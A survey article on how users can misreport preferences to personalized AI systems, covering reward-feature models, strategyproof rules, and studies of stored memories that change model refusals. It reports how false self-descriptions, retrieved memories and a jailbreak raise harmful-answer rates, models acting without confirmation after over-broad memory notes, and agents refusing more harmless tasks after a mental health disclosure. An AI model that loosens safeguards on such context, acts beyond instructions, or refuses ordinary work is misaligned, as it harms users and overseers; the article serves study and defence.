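# Strategic manipulation of personalized preference elicitation by users

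## How a system learns one user's preferences, and what counts as manipulation

Users strategically manipulate personalized preference elicitation when they give an AI system false answers, ratings or self-descriptions to change how it behaves. Preference elicitation means learning what a person wants from their comparisons, ratings, statements or behavior. It is personalized when the system keeps a separate record for each user. Assistants that run on large language models now do this routinely. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all carry a memory of the user from one conversation to the next. Users who know about such a record can add false information to it, for reasons ranging from convenience to malice. Economists long ago encountered a similar problem in voting and auctions, where people can also gain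 by hiding what they want, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

### Learning from comparisons

Most of the methods build on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments when nobody can write down a rule for a good answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer questions and follow instructions. They then show people pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use the choices to train a reward model, which scores any response by how much people will probably like it. Finally, the language model writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT set this pattern in 2022. RLHF is now one part of a longer sequence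 that also includes training on problems with checkable answers, but it remains the main tool for matters of taste such as tone and style.

Raters provide the comparisons that train a shared model. Users are the people the finished system serves, and they can also be raters.

The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

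P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives about 0.73, so roughly 73 comparisons in 100 should favor A. In training, developers start with the choices and look for the scores that make those choices as likely as possible.

Differentiating the formula shows that, at each training step, an answer changes the gap between the scores of A and B in proportion to the probability the model gave to the opposite answer. In the example, that probability is 0.27 for a vote for A, which widens the gap, and 0.73 for a vote for B, which narrows it. A vote for B, which contradicts the current model, therefore changes the gap about 2.7 times as much as a vote for A, whether or not the vote is sincere.

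### One reward model for people who disagree

An ordinary reward model treats all raters as one person. Li, Lipton and Leqi (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, proved that the model's fitted probability of preferring response A to response B equals the share of raters who chose A. The model doesn't retain which raters chose which response.

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, illustrate the drawback of ignoring individual preferences. Suppose 51% of an audience prefer the first of two answers to a subjective question and 49% prefer the second. A provider that always gives the first answer leaves 49% of users unhappy all the time. A provider that mixes the answers in the same proportions leaves everybody unhappy about half the time.

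Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the same 51–49 split gives a score gap of about 0.04. The gap would be the same if every rater were nearly indifferent, so one cannot tell from the scores whether the public has no strong views or is divided into two camps with opposite ones. If each person's taste is firm and the provider knows who is asking, the share of satisfied users rises from 51% to 100%. Barreto and colleagues show more generally that a provider that knows the user's preferences before choosing never does worse on average than one that must choose without knowing them.

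The problem gets worse when people differ in several ways at once. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) describes a case where 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful qualifications. Gârbacea notes that a user in the 40% may also be in the minority on formality and level of detail. If three such 60/40 splits were independent, only about 22% of people would be in the majority on all three.

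Li and colleagues allow that averaging preferences into a single standard may be reasonable for things like factuality and safety, where the aim is to find what people have in common. But a provider that holds some standards fixed for everyone gives some users a reason to get around them.

### Ways of personalizing

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, write that the dominant training methods learn a single policy and apply it to all users. Several other methods adapt to individual users, and they differ in what the user supplies and therefore in where false information can enter.

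Some developers change the reward model itself. In a reward-feature model, all users share a set of learned criteria, called shared features. Each user also has a short list of numbers, called user weights, that represent how much that person values each criterion. The user sets these weights by answering a few comparisons between two responses, and answers falsely by choosing the response they like less.

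Profiles and memories are stored facts about the user that the provider gives to the language model as text with each question, sometimes after a search picks out the relevant ones. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a keyword search may match surface words and miss what the user needs. How widely a false memory affects answers also depends on the provider's instructions to the model. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) prints two sets of these instructions. One tells the model to use memories where they are relevant and not to force unrelated ones in. The other tells it always to look for a connection to the user's background, even for general or factual questions. Under the second set, one invented detail about a person's job could affect answers on subjects unrelated to work.

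A profile can also hold values instead of facts. Poole and Jahanbakhsh describe each user with a Schwartz profile, a standard psychological inventory of values, and select the values relevant to the question before adapting the response. Selecting values worked better than giving the model the whole profile.

A per-user adapter is a small set of extra parameters that a developer trains for one person while the rest of the model stays fixed. The common type is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) describes ways to avoid training an adapter from scratch for each user, including P2P, which turns a user's profile and history directly into adapter parameters. All of these methods rely on the user's past behavior or description, so a misleading history produces an adapter that misrepresents the user.

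The simplest method is for the user to give a standing instruction, such as a request for short answers without jargon. Such a request is neither true nor false, but an instruction can also include a claim about the user, such as that they are a nurse, and that claim could be false.

### Misreports and strategyproof rules

A misreport is false feedback or a false self-description that a person gives to change the system's behavior. Someone who clicks the wrong button by mistake is not misreporting, and neither is someone who truthfully asks for blunter answers. Behavior can also be a misreport. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) describes a user who leaves a liked item unclicked to change later recommendations.

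*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) formally defines misreporting by raters. Each rater has a true reward function, and a truthful rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry probabilities for that function, so even an honest rater will sometimes pick the response they like less overall. A misreporting rater answers according to some other reward function. A single odd choice therefore doesn't prove misreporting, because the definition concerns the preferences behind a rater's answers.

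A rule for turning reports into behavior is strategyproof (economists also say "dominant-strategy incentive compatible") if no one can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. A person gains if they do better by their own true preferences, on average over the chance in their answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues also use a weaker version, which allows gains from misreporting up to a small fixed amount. Researchers who study learned auctions and voting rules call the largest gain a person could get by misreporting "regret" (reviewed in An and Du, 2026, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*). A strategyproof rule has zero regret for everyone.

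Suppose three people share one assistant with a single setting for answer length. Their ideal lengths are 100, 200 and 600 words, and each is less happy the further the answers are from their ideal. The assistant uses the average of the lengths they report. If all three tell the truth, answers run to 300 words, which is 300 too few for the third person. If that person claims to want 1,500 words, the average rises to 600, exactly their ideal, and the other two are worse off. The third person's regret from telling the truth is therefore 300 words.

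Now suppose the assistant uses the middle report instead, which is 200 words when everyone is truthful. If the third person claims 1,500 or 15,000, the middle report is still 200, and a claim below 200 would only make the answers shorter. The other two cannot gain by misreporting either, so the rule is strategyproof. But it only protects against one person acting alone. If the second person were willing to help the third by overstating too, together they could set the length to whatever they liked.

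If each of the three people has a separate setting, the conflict goes away, because everyone gets the length they ask for and a false report only worsens the answers received by the person who made it. The conflict returns in another form if the provider caps answers at 300 words to save money but lifts the cap for people who say they need long answers for work, because the third person then has a reason to lie about having a job that requires them.

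### Who misreports, and why

The same false answer can come from people with very different aims, and the right response to it depends on the aim.

Some people misreport their preferences to correct a system's wrong inference about them. For example, a parent who asks for children's jokes one evening may get silly answers for a week, and may overrate every serious answer until the silliness stops. Those ratings are misreports by the strict definition, but they bring the system closer to what the parent wants. *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* (2022) studies a simple model of this situation, in which people have their own, mostly accurate information about the right answer and adjust their data when the system is about to get it wrong. In simulations on synthetic data, for most levels of accuracy, the system did better when people adjusted their data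 than when they reported it unchanged. A provider can make such workarounds unnecessary by letting people edit the record directly. Gârbacea argues that users must be able to view, correct and delete the preferences a system has learned about them, and to override any of them manually.

Other people seek an advantage over what an honest report would get them, and they accept or ignore the harm to others, like the third person with the shared setting. Kleine Buening and colleagues have raters of this type in mind, such as those who misstate their preferences so that a language model will favor narratives they agree with. If a rule takes away the gain, these people have no reason left to lie.

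A third group intends harm. Some want to damage a model for everyone, which is the usual aim of data poisoning, in which an attacker adds or alters training data. Others want dangerous help that the system would normally refuse. Removing the gain from lying does little to stop either, because a saboteur doesn't mind getting worse answers and a person who wants instructions for a weapon can report that preference honestly. A strategyproof rule makes honesty that person's best policy but doesn't determine how the system should respond. Researchers who study poisoning therefore take a different approach from those who study incentives. They usually assume that some fraction of the data is corrupt and examine how well a method can still learn from the rest.

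These distinctions are less clear in practice. A patient who cannot get an assistant to discuss the safe dose of their own medicine might claim to be a nurse. The claim is false and gets around a limit. Whether it is closer to a correction or to an abuse depends on whether the refusal was right for that patient, and people will disagree about that.

### Whose answers change, and whose limits apply

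The effect of a misreport depends partly on whether it changes only the user's own output or other people's as well. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) contrasts a recommender system, where each user gets an individual result, with an election, where everyone gets the same winner. Ordinary RLHF resembles an election because all the raters' answers go into one model. An and Du describe it as an implicit voting rule, most often the Borda count. When people share a result, voting theory applies, including the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which leaves very few strategyproof rules when there are three or more options.

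Personalization usually moves only part of the system out of that setting. In a reward-feature model, the user weights belong to one person, but the shared features come from many people's comparisons. If the provider retrains the features on user feedback, a false answer meant to adjust one person's weights can change the criteria for everybody. Some people aim for this kind of spillover. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) reports that TikTok users changed whom they followed and what they shared to fit their feeds to their identities, and also to reach other people's feeds and resist the suppression of marginalized groups.

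A user's incentive to lie also depends on whether the provider wants only what the user wants or also enforces limits of its own. If the provider's sole aim is to please the user, users who lie about their tastes mostly hurt themselves. *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) models the case where the system has its own objective as a game. The user decides which data to release, considering how the system will interpret it, and the system has to infer from the report what the user may have held back. For language models, the conflict is usually about limits. Gârbacea would let users decide style, tone, format and technical level, allow personalization on sensitive or value-laden topics only with safeguards, and keep factual accuracy and protection from harm the same for everyone. Users have little reason to lie about the tone they prefer, since they can get it by asking, but they do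 have a reason to lie about themselves when a different self-description might get an answer that the system would otherwise refuse.

A misreport can get around a limit without changing anyone else's answers, as when the patient poses as a nurse. It can also change other people's answers without breaking a limit, as when a rater exaggerates a liking for long responses. A group that rewards a shared model for dropping its refusals does both, and the people who then receive the unsafe answers may have told the system nothing false.

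## Reward-feature models and the gain from misreporting one's own weights

In a reward-feature model, each user has separate weights, so a user who gives false answers can change their own results without affecting anyone else's. This makes it the simplest setting for studying whether users benefit from misreporting their preferences. The answer depends on how the provider estimates the weights and uses them to choose a response.

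### From shared features to personal weights

Barreto and colleagues write a user's reward for a response y to a prompt x as a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = φ(x, y) · w = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + … + φ_d w_d

Here φ(x, y) is a list of d numbers that score the response on the shared features, and w is the list of the user's weights on those features. Suppose the features are brevity and formality, and a response scores 0.8 on brevity and −0.5 on formality. A user with weights 2 and 1 values it at 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1. A user who dislikes formality, with weights 2 and −1, values it at 1.6 + 0.5 = 2.1.

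Developers first learn φ from many raters. They label every comparison with an anonymous rater number, replace the last layer of a language model with d outputs, and adjust the network and all the raters' weights together until the Bradley–Terry formula fits the choices as well as possible. Developers don't specify the features, and raters don't have to explain their choices. Because all the raters share the same d features, those features have to capture criteria that many of them use. If d is too large, the result can amount to a separate model for each rater, which doesn't help to model a new rater.

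The developers then freeze φ and fit only w to each new user, who compares a few pairs of responses. They use logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features in each pair to find the weights that make the user's choices most likely. This method cannot get stuck on a suboptimal solution. As long as φ stays frozen, a false answer at this stage does not affect other users.

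Barreto and colleagues also prove a bound on the error of reward-feature models. With a fixed number of raters, part of the bound remains no matter how many comparisons each rater makes. For a fixed budget of comparisons, the bound is smallest when each comparison comes from a newly sampled rater. Features learned from a few raters who each make many comparisons may therefore fail to capture what a new user cares about.

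### Tests with synthetic users

Barreto and colleagues used synthetic users so that they would know exactly what each user wanted. They defined 13 features that a program can compute, including response length, the share of adverbs, and the share of words that are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each synthetic user either likes or dislikes each feature, which allows 2¹³ = 8,192 different users. The model had no access to these 13 features and had to learn its own from the users' comparisons. In the standard setup, 60 synthetic users acted as raters on UltraFeedback, a public dataset with about 61,000 training pairs, and another 500 were used to test how well the model adapted to new users. A version with 32 learned features predicted the new users' choices as follows.

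| Comparisons from the new user | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

An ordinary reward model scored 62.6%. Users get most of the benefit after about 30 comparisons, but a user who answers only five is better off with the ordinary model.

The rater labels mattered a great deal. Refitting only the last layer of the ordinary reward model to each user with ten comparisons gave an accuracy of 62.9%, hardly better than no adaptation. Features learned without the rater labels had apparently lost most of the differences between people.

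The researchers also used the personal rewards to select responses. For each prompt, they collected 40 responses from two of Google's Gemma 2 models, then used the personal model and the ordinary one to each select the highest-scoring response from the first n. The synthetic users preferred the personal model's selection more often, and the gap widened as n increased.

These users are more consistent than people, since they always apply their formula and never change their preferences. In a more realistic test, existing reward models trained on human choices stood in for users, and the personal model matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. However, even those reward models represent the averaged taste of many people.

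### PReF and LoRe

Two other groups developed almost the same architecture at about the same time. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, call theirs PReF, and their main addition is a way of choosing the questions. After each answer, the system finds the combination of features for which its estimate of the user's weights is least certain, and generates two responses that differ along that combination. Between 10 and 20 such questions are enough to estimate the weights. Fifteen of them achieved an accuracy that took more than 40 random questions to reach, so each false answer should also have a larger effect on the estimate. The paired responses may also differ in more obvious ways, which would help a user guess what a question is about.

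PReF was also tested with 28 volunteers, who each compared 30 pairs of responses. The system learned from the first 15 pairs. Each of the last 15 pairs contained a default response from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, and a personalized version of it. The volunteers chose the personalized version 67% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adds the restriction that each user's weights must be zero or more and add up to 1. A user therefore cannot raise all the weights at once, and can express dislike of a feature only if another feature measures its opposite.

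Published results conflict on how much LoRe helps real users. On PRISM, a dataset of conversations with about 1,500 people from 75 countries, Bose and colleagues reported 71.0% accuracy for LoRe from about four comparisons per person, against 62.5% for an ordinary reward model. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, ran both models on the same dataset and got 63.0% for LoRe and 64.4% for the ordinary model. With so few answers per person, small differences in setup may determine which model scores higher.

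Accuracy may also not be the right thing to measure. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested LoRe, a modified PReF and several other methods with reward-guided decoding, in which a language model chooses each next word by adding the personal reward to its own score for the word. The researchers ranked the methods by how often the reward model alone identified the response a user preferred, and again by how often the combined score did. On a dataset of Reddit summaries, Kendall's τ between the two rankings was between 0.08 and 0.31, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

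Rezk and colleagues then had the adapted models write titles for researchers' abstracts and measured how many words these shared with the titles the researchers had used. On a language model with 7 billion parameters, an ordinary reward model and a LoRe model both scored 46.0 for overlap, although the first ranked pairs of titles correctly 85% of the time and the second 66%. Putting some of the researcher's earlier choices into the prompt, with no reward model, scored 48.9. This language model is small by current standards, and word overlap is a crude guide to what an author would like. Still, a user who shifts their weights may see much less change in the responses than the accuracy figures suggest.

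### When the provider returns the highest-scoring response

The calculations below are illustrations, not published results, unless a source is named. They start with a case in which a user gains nothing by lying.

Suppose the provider generates a set of candidate responses, scores each one with the weights the user reports, and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose also that the features cover everything the user cares about and that the report affects nobody else. Let w be the user's true weights and v the reported ones, and let y_w and y_v be the responses that these two reports produce. Then

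φ(y_v) · w ≤ max over all y of φ(y) · w = φ(y_w) · w

The left side is the value, under the user's true weights, of the response they get by misreporting, and the right side is the value of the response they get by reporting honestly. Honest reporting is therefore optimal for every prompt and every set of candidates. Some misreports are harmless. For example, tripling every weight triples every score and leaves the order unchanged. Any other misreport gets the user either the same response or one they like less.

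The proof relies on the provider returning the top response, the estimate matching the report, and the set of features being complete. A real system may not meet these conditions.

### When the provider keeps the model close to a reference

Many providers don't simply return the top response. They train or steer the language model toward high rewards and penalize it for moving away from a reference model, usually the same model before the adjustment. The penalty keeps the text fluent and limits the damage from errors in the reward. Its size is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Under this penalty the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

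π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

where π₀(y) is the reference model's probability for the response. Responses with higher rewards become more likely, but those with lower rewards don't disappear.

In one example, responses A and B are equally likely under the reference model, the user values A one point more than B, and β = 1. If the user reports honest weights, the system returns A with probability 1/(1 + e^−1), or 73%. If the user triples every weight, the reported gap becomes 3 and the system returns A 95% of the time, so misreporting makes the user more likely to get the response they prefer.

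The same thing happens with any number of responses. Let the user multiply the true weights by s, and write E[r] for the expected true reward under the resulting policy. Raising s changes the logarithm of each response's probability at the rate (r(y) − E[r])/β, so responses that are better than average gain probability and the rest lose it. Multiplying each rate by the response's probability and true reward, and adding up, gives

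dE[r]/ds = Var(r)/β

A variance is never negative, so under these assumptions exaggerating never hurts the user, and it helps as long as the policy still mixes responses that the user values differently. The gain shrinks as s grows. In the example, the variance falls from about 0.20 at honest weights to 0.05 after the weights are tripled.

A user who only answers comparisons can still exaggerate a preference by answering more consistently than they honestly would. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, more consistent choices produce a higher estimate of preference strength, so a user with a true gap of 1 who chooses A in 95 comparisons out of 100, instead of the honest 73, gets an estimated gap of about 3. The user doesn't need to know the features to do this, only to pick their usual favorite even when the other response looks better.

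Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report a closely related result in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, where the provider exaggerates the user's preferences on their behalf. In their example, with β = 1, a language model gives a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values these at 1 and 2. If the provider passes on the true values, the neutral response appears 23% of the time and the user's expected reward is 1.23. If it passes on 0 and 3 instead, the neutral response appears 69% of the time and the user's expected reward rises to 1.69.

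They also prove which exaggeration is best when rewards must stay between 0 and some maximum. The provider should give the maximum to every response above a threshold and zero to every response below it, where the threshold equals the average true reward that the user ends up receiving. In their experiments, a smoothed version of this rule raised average rewards in all the settings they tested. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated the resulting responses better than or equal to those from the unaltered reward in about 67% of comparisons.

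The provider can make honesty optimal again by finding the best permitted exaggeration of whatever the user reports. A user who lies then only gets the policy for some other reward within the same limits, which cannot serve them better than the policy chosen for their true tastes. Choosing the best of n candidates is a simpler way to get the same effect, because multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change which is highest.

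LoRe's fixed budget prevents a user from tripling every weight, but the user can still gain by moving weight from a lesser concern to a greater one. Consider someone with true weights of 0.6 on brevity and 0.4 on formality, again with β = 1. On one question, two equally likely responses differ only by one point of brevity, and on another, they differ only by one point of formality. Honest weights give a total expected reward of 0.627 over the two questions. Claiming to care only about brevity gives 0.639, because the gain from better odds on the first question exceeds the loss from a random choice on the second. This is an improvement of about 2%, far smaller than the gain from tripling.

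### When the provider pulls estimates toward the average user

In Barreto and colleagues' tests, the personal model did worse with only five comparisons than a model that ignored individual differences. Providers therefore have good reason to start from a typical user and adjust the estimate only partway toward a newcomer's answers. In a similar method from Cai and colleagues, every user starts from the same learned weights, and a new user's answers adjust them by one or a few small steps. On PRISM, the best version of this method reached 65.3%, about one point above their ordinary model.

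Suppose the weight on brevity runs from 0 to 1, the average user's weight is 0.5, and the provider's estimate is halfway between that average and the user's report. A user who honestly reports a true weight of 0.8 gets an estimate of (0.5 + 0.8)/2 = 0.65. To get 0.8, they would have to report 1.1, which the scale doesn't allow, but reporting the maximum of 1 gives 0.75, which is closer to their true weight than 0.65. A user with a true weight of 0.6 can get an exact estimate by reporting 0.7.

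Users still have this incentive when the system chooses the best of n candidates. The proof above shows that users do best when the system works from their true weights, and here a false report gets it to do so by correcting a wrong inference, as the parent's inflated ratings for serious answers did. People with unusual tastes have the most to correct and are the first to reach the end of the scale.

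Shenfeld and colleagues add a penalty on large weights, which pulls estimates toward zero instead of toward an average person's weights. If the penalty shrank every weight by the same proportion, the responses would keep their order, and a user who is shown only the top response would have nothing to correct by misreporting. In practice, such a penalty shrinks a weight more when the user's answers contain little information about it, so a user might exaggerate a preference that the questions barely covered.

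Widespread exaggeration would also change how a provider should interpret the reports. If everyone in the example reported whatever cancels the pull toward the average, a person with true weight t would report 2t − 0.5. The average report would still be 0.5, apart from the effect of users who hit the ends of the scale, but the reports would be twice as spread out as the true weights. A provider that expected this could discount all reports, which would move an honest user's estimate even closer to the average. Exaggeration by some users can therefore hurt honest ones even while φ stays frozen.

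### When a feature is missing

A user may care about something that none of the features measure. Suppose the features are brevity and formality. A user puts a weight of 1 on brevity, 0 on formality, and 2 on references to sources, which the system cannot measure. One candidate is brief and informal and has no references, so its true value is 1. The other is long and formal and has references, so its true value is 2.

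If the user reports the true weights on the two available features, 1 and 0, the system returns the brief response. If the user claims a weight of 2 on formality, the system returns the formal one and the user gains a point, because formality stands in for the missing feature, references. But a long, formal response without references is worth nothing to this user. If a share q of the formal responses have references, misreporting is worth 2q on average, compared with 1 for reporting truthfully, so misreporting benefits the user when q is above one half.

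Honest comparisons can produce the same substitution. If the formal responses in the pairs usually have references, a user who wants references will choose the formal ones, and logistic regression will assign a positive weight to formality. A deliberate misreport makes a difference when the user states weights directly, or when the pairs don't show the connection between formality and references that holds in everyday use.

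More features would reduce the need for stand-ins but make each user's weights harder to estimate. With 40 answers per user, Shenfeld and colleagues found diminishing returns beyond six base functions (their term for shared features), and Cai and colleagues saw no clear gain beyond two. A provider that adds features without asking more questions will probably have to pull estimates harder toward the average, which gives users with unusual tastes more reason to exaggerate. Developers can also add features by hand for agreed standards such as safety, as Barreto and colleagues suggest, though whether users should control the weights on those features is a separate question.

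Few users could invent a consistent set of false weights on 32 unnamed features. The features are columns of numbers, and Barreto and colleagues note that people often cannot say why they prefer one response to another. Some features do seem to match everyday ideas, however. When Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 label theirs from examples, the labels included formality and conciseness, so a user could plausibly fake a taste for formal prose.

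### What exaggeration costs the user

The gain from scaling up one's weights depends on the reward model being right. In the earlier example with two equally likely responses, suppose the model scores B one point above A, but the user prefers A. The user gets A 27% of the time with honest weights and 5% of the time after tripling them.

In Barreto and colleagues' tests, the model ranked roughly 77% of pairs correctly after 30 comparisons. At that accuracy, if the gaps it predicts are as large when it is wrong as when it is right, a user who reports honest weights gets the response they prefer about 62% of the time, and a user who triples them gets it about 74% of the time. The gain is 12 percentage points, compared with 22 for a perfect model. It falls to zero when the model is right half the time, and on subjects where the model is right less often than that, exaggerating makes the user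 less likely to get the response they prefer.

This calculation probably overstates the gain from exaggeration, because the model's highest scores are less reliable than its accuracy on ordinary pairs suggests. Among many possible responses, those with the highest scores include an unusual number that the model overrates, and larger weights push the system toward them. The result is usually called reward hacking, where responses that people don't like get high scores. Wang and colleagues warn of it when they reject giving the preferred response an infinite reward, and they cap the rewards to limit how far the policy can move from the reference model.

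Rezk and colleagues measured how large the gap between scores and results can become. They had each reward model score the titles it had helped write against the language model's unaided titles. On the 7-billion-parameter model, a variant of LoRe scored its own titles higher 96% of the time. Yet those titles had an average overlap of 41.1 with the researchers' real titles, compared with 45.5 for the unaided ones, although the results varied widely between runs. A user who tripled their weights in such a system would mostly amplify its mistakes.

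Choosing among finished responses limits the damage somewhat. Barreto and colleagues point out that the language model acts as a safeguard when the personal reward only reorders responses the model has already written. A user who exaggerates could still get the most overrated of 40 candidates, but the model might have given that response anyway.

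## Stored memories and profiles that change what a model refuses

Misreporting weights mostly changes which of several acceptable responses a user gets, but stored facts about the user can change whether the model answers at all. The patient who poses as a nurse is relying on this. Unlocking means using personalization to get a system to do something it would refuse by default. Most experiments on unlocking use memories that are true of the user, but they also suggest what false memories could achieve, because the model would receive the same text either way.

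### Harmful requests with and without memories

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, gave language models the same harmful requests with and without memories of the user in the prompt. Their benchmark, PS-Bench, has 750 requests in eight categories, including self-harm, financial crime, hate speech and privacy. The memories came from ten fictional people's ordinary conversations about topics such as hobbies, work and plans. Five memory systems each stored these conversations differently and retrieved three memories for each request.

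An automatic judge labeled an answer harmful if it accepted the request's premise, followed the instruction and gave details someone could act on. The judge's labels matched those of human annotators on 96.3% of a sample of 160 answers. The attack success rate is the share of requests that received a harmful answer.

| Model | No memories | With memories: lowest of five systems | With memories: highest of five systems |
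|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5% | 29.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9% | 24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4% | 30.9% |

Memories raised the average rate of harmful answers in all 25 combinations of model and memory system. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the largest increase, giving more than three times as many harmful answers with one of the systems. Its rate on self-harm requests rose from 1% to between 20% and 40%. GPT-4o-mini changed least, but it had the highest rate without memories.

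The published requests range in severity from a person asking how to end their life to an insulting question about a president, so a rate of 30% doesn't mean that 30% of the answers were dangerous. The privacy rate also depends on what the memory contains, because a model can only reveal private details stored there. When the researchers added invented details such as addresses and phone numbers to the conversations, GPT-4o-mini's privacy rate with a system called A-Mem rose from 9.4% to 23.4%.

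### Intent legitimation

Guo and colleagues propose a cause they call "intent legitimation," in which harmless personal facts lead the model to assume a harmless purpose and so treat a harmful request as justified. In one of their examples, a model with memories of a user's hikes interpreted a harmful request about fire as a question about campfires and gave detailed instructions.

To test this explanation, the researchers gave some of the fictional people extra conversations on a single theme: irritability, depression, illness, money trouble or loneliness. Harmful answers became more common mainly in the categories that matched the theme, and stayed level or became less common elsewhere. For GPT-4o with the memory system LDAgent, the average rate of harmful answers across the seven categories other than privacy was about 31% both before and after the additions. This pattern makes sense because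 the system looks for memories that resemble the request. A request about fraud is likely to bring up the user's money troubles, which are also the facts most likely to make the request seem understandable.

The researchers conclude that the match in theme matters, not the amount of memory. That seems right for the amount stored, but the amount retrieved also matters. With LDAgent and GPT-4o-mini, the rate was 25.1% with one retrieved memory, 28.1% with three and 31.2% with ten. Adding a written profile of the user's character to the three memories raised the rate from 28.1% to 33.6%.

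They also looked at Qwen3-8B's internal representations, the lists of numbers the model computes as it reads a text, and found the direction that best separated known harmful requests from harmless ones. The PS-Bench requests lay near the harmful end when the model read them alone, and shifted toward the harmless end when memories were included. This fits intent legitimation, but it is weak evidence because adding any harmless text to a harmful request might cause the same shift.

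A model might also be more likely to go along with any user it has more information about. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* reports that profiles and retrieved memories made 13 models agree with users more. The theme experiment suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, because a general tendency to agree should raise the rate in every category.

### How the memory system affects the risk

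Of the five memory systems, Mem0 raised the attack success rate least on every model except GPT-4o. Guo and colleagues suggest that it does better because it stores abstract facts, while A-Mem and MemOS keep detailed episodes. This explanation doesn't fit their own examples very well, since MemOS and MemU return general summaries of the user's interests there, while Mem0 returns short, dated records with little added interpretation. Despite its general summaries, MemU had the highest rate on GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B. Mem0 may do better because it adds less interpretation, which gives the model less to use as an excuse for complying.

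Work on newer models supports the idea that interpretation adds risk. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had models do minor coding chores for a user who told them to stop asking for confirmation. The models wrote notes about this, and in later sessions they faced simulated high-stakes tasks where they should have checked first. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without checking in fewer than 1% of cases. With the notes, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% of cases and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the set of tasks. A model judge rated 93% of the notes as broader than what the user had said. On tasks with a single action, the notes led to 4 to 20 times as many unsafe actions as the original transcripts did.

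These tests measured carelessness, not willingness to help with harmful requests. Still, they show how a true statement about one situation can become a standing permission. The danger may also grow over time, since *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) found that violations increased as harmless history built up in tests of office assistants and tool-using agents.

### Checking memories before using them

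Guo and colleagues tested a two-step defense. The model first checks whether any retrieved memories could make a harmful request seem justified. If so, it writes a short reminder not to relax its standards because of personal information, then reads the reminder before answering.

On GPT-4o-mini, the defense cut the attack success rate from 28.7% to 19.6% with MemOS, from 28.5% to 19.4% with MemU, and from 29.7% to 24.1% with A-Mem. The first two results are below the model's 23.1% rate with no memories, so the reminder must do more than cancel the effect of the memories. It probably also works as a general warning to be careful. This weakens the researchers' argument that the defense's success shows that intent legitimation is the main cause.

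On a test of questions about past conversations, MemOS and MemU scored about the same with the defense as without it, but A-Mem's score fell from 30.0 to 21.2 in the detailed results, although a summary table gives 24.4. The test measures how well a system recalls facts, so it can't show whether the reminder also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

### When personal context makes a model more cautious

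Personal context doesn't always weaken refusals. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, Yildirim (2026) tested agents, which are models that use tools for multi-step tasks, on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks and harmless counterparts. Each model received the tasks with no information about the user, with a short biography that mentioned an ordinary office job and a few hobbies, and with the same biography plus a sentence disclosing a mental health condition. A judge model scored how much of each task the agent completed.

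On harmful tasks, DeepSeek 3.2's average score fell from 38.9% with no biography to 32.1% with one, and to 29.2% with the disclosure. Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 51.8% to 46.9% with the biography and 45.1% with the disclosure. Most other models' scores also fell, mainly because the models refused more often. The additional effect of the disclosure was modest, and for some models it could have been due to chance.

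Refusals also rose on harmless tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 28% of these with no biography, 38% with one and 46% with the disclosure of a mental health condition. People who tell an agent about such a condition may therefore get less help with ordinary work, which gives them a reason to hide the condition.

Yildirim then added a simple jailbreak, text meant to stop a model from refusing. DeepSeek 3.2 no longer refused anything, and it scored above 83% on harmful tasks with or without a biography. Adding the biography and disclosure lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score from 55.9% to 43.8% but raised Gemini 3 Pro's from 22.8% to 27.7%.

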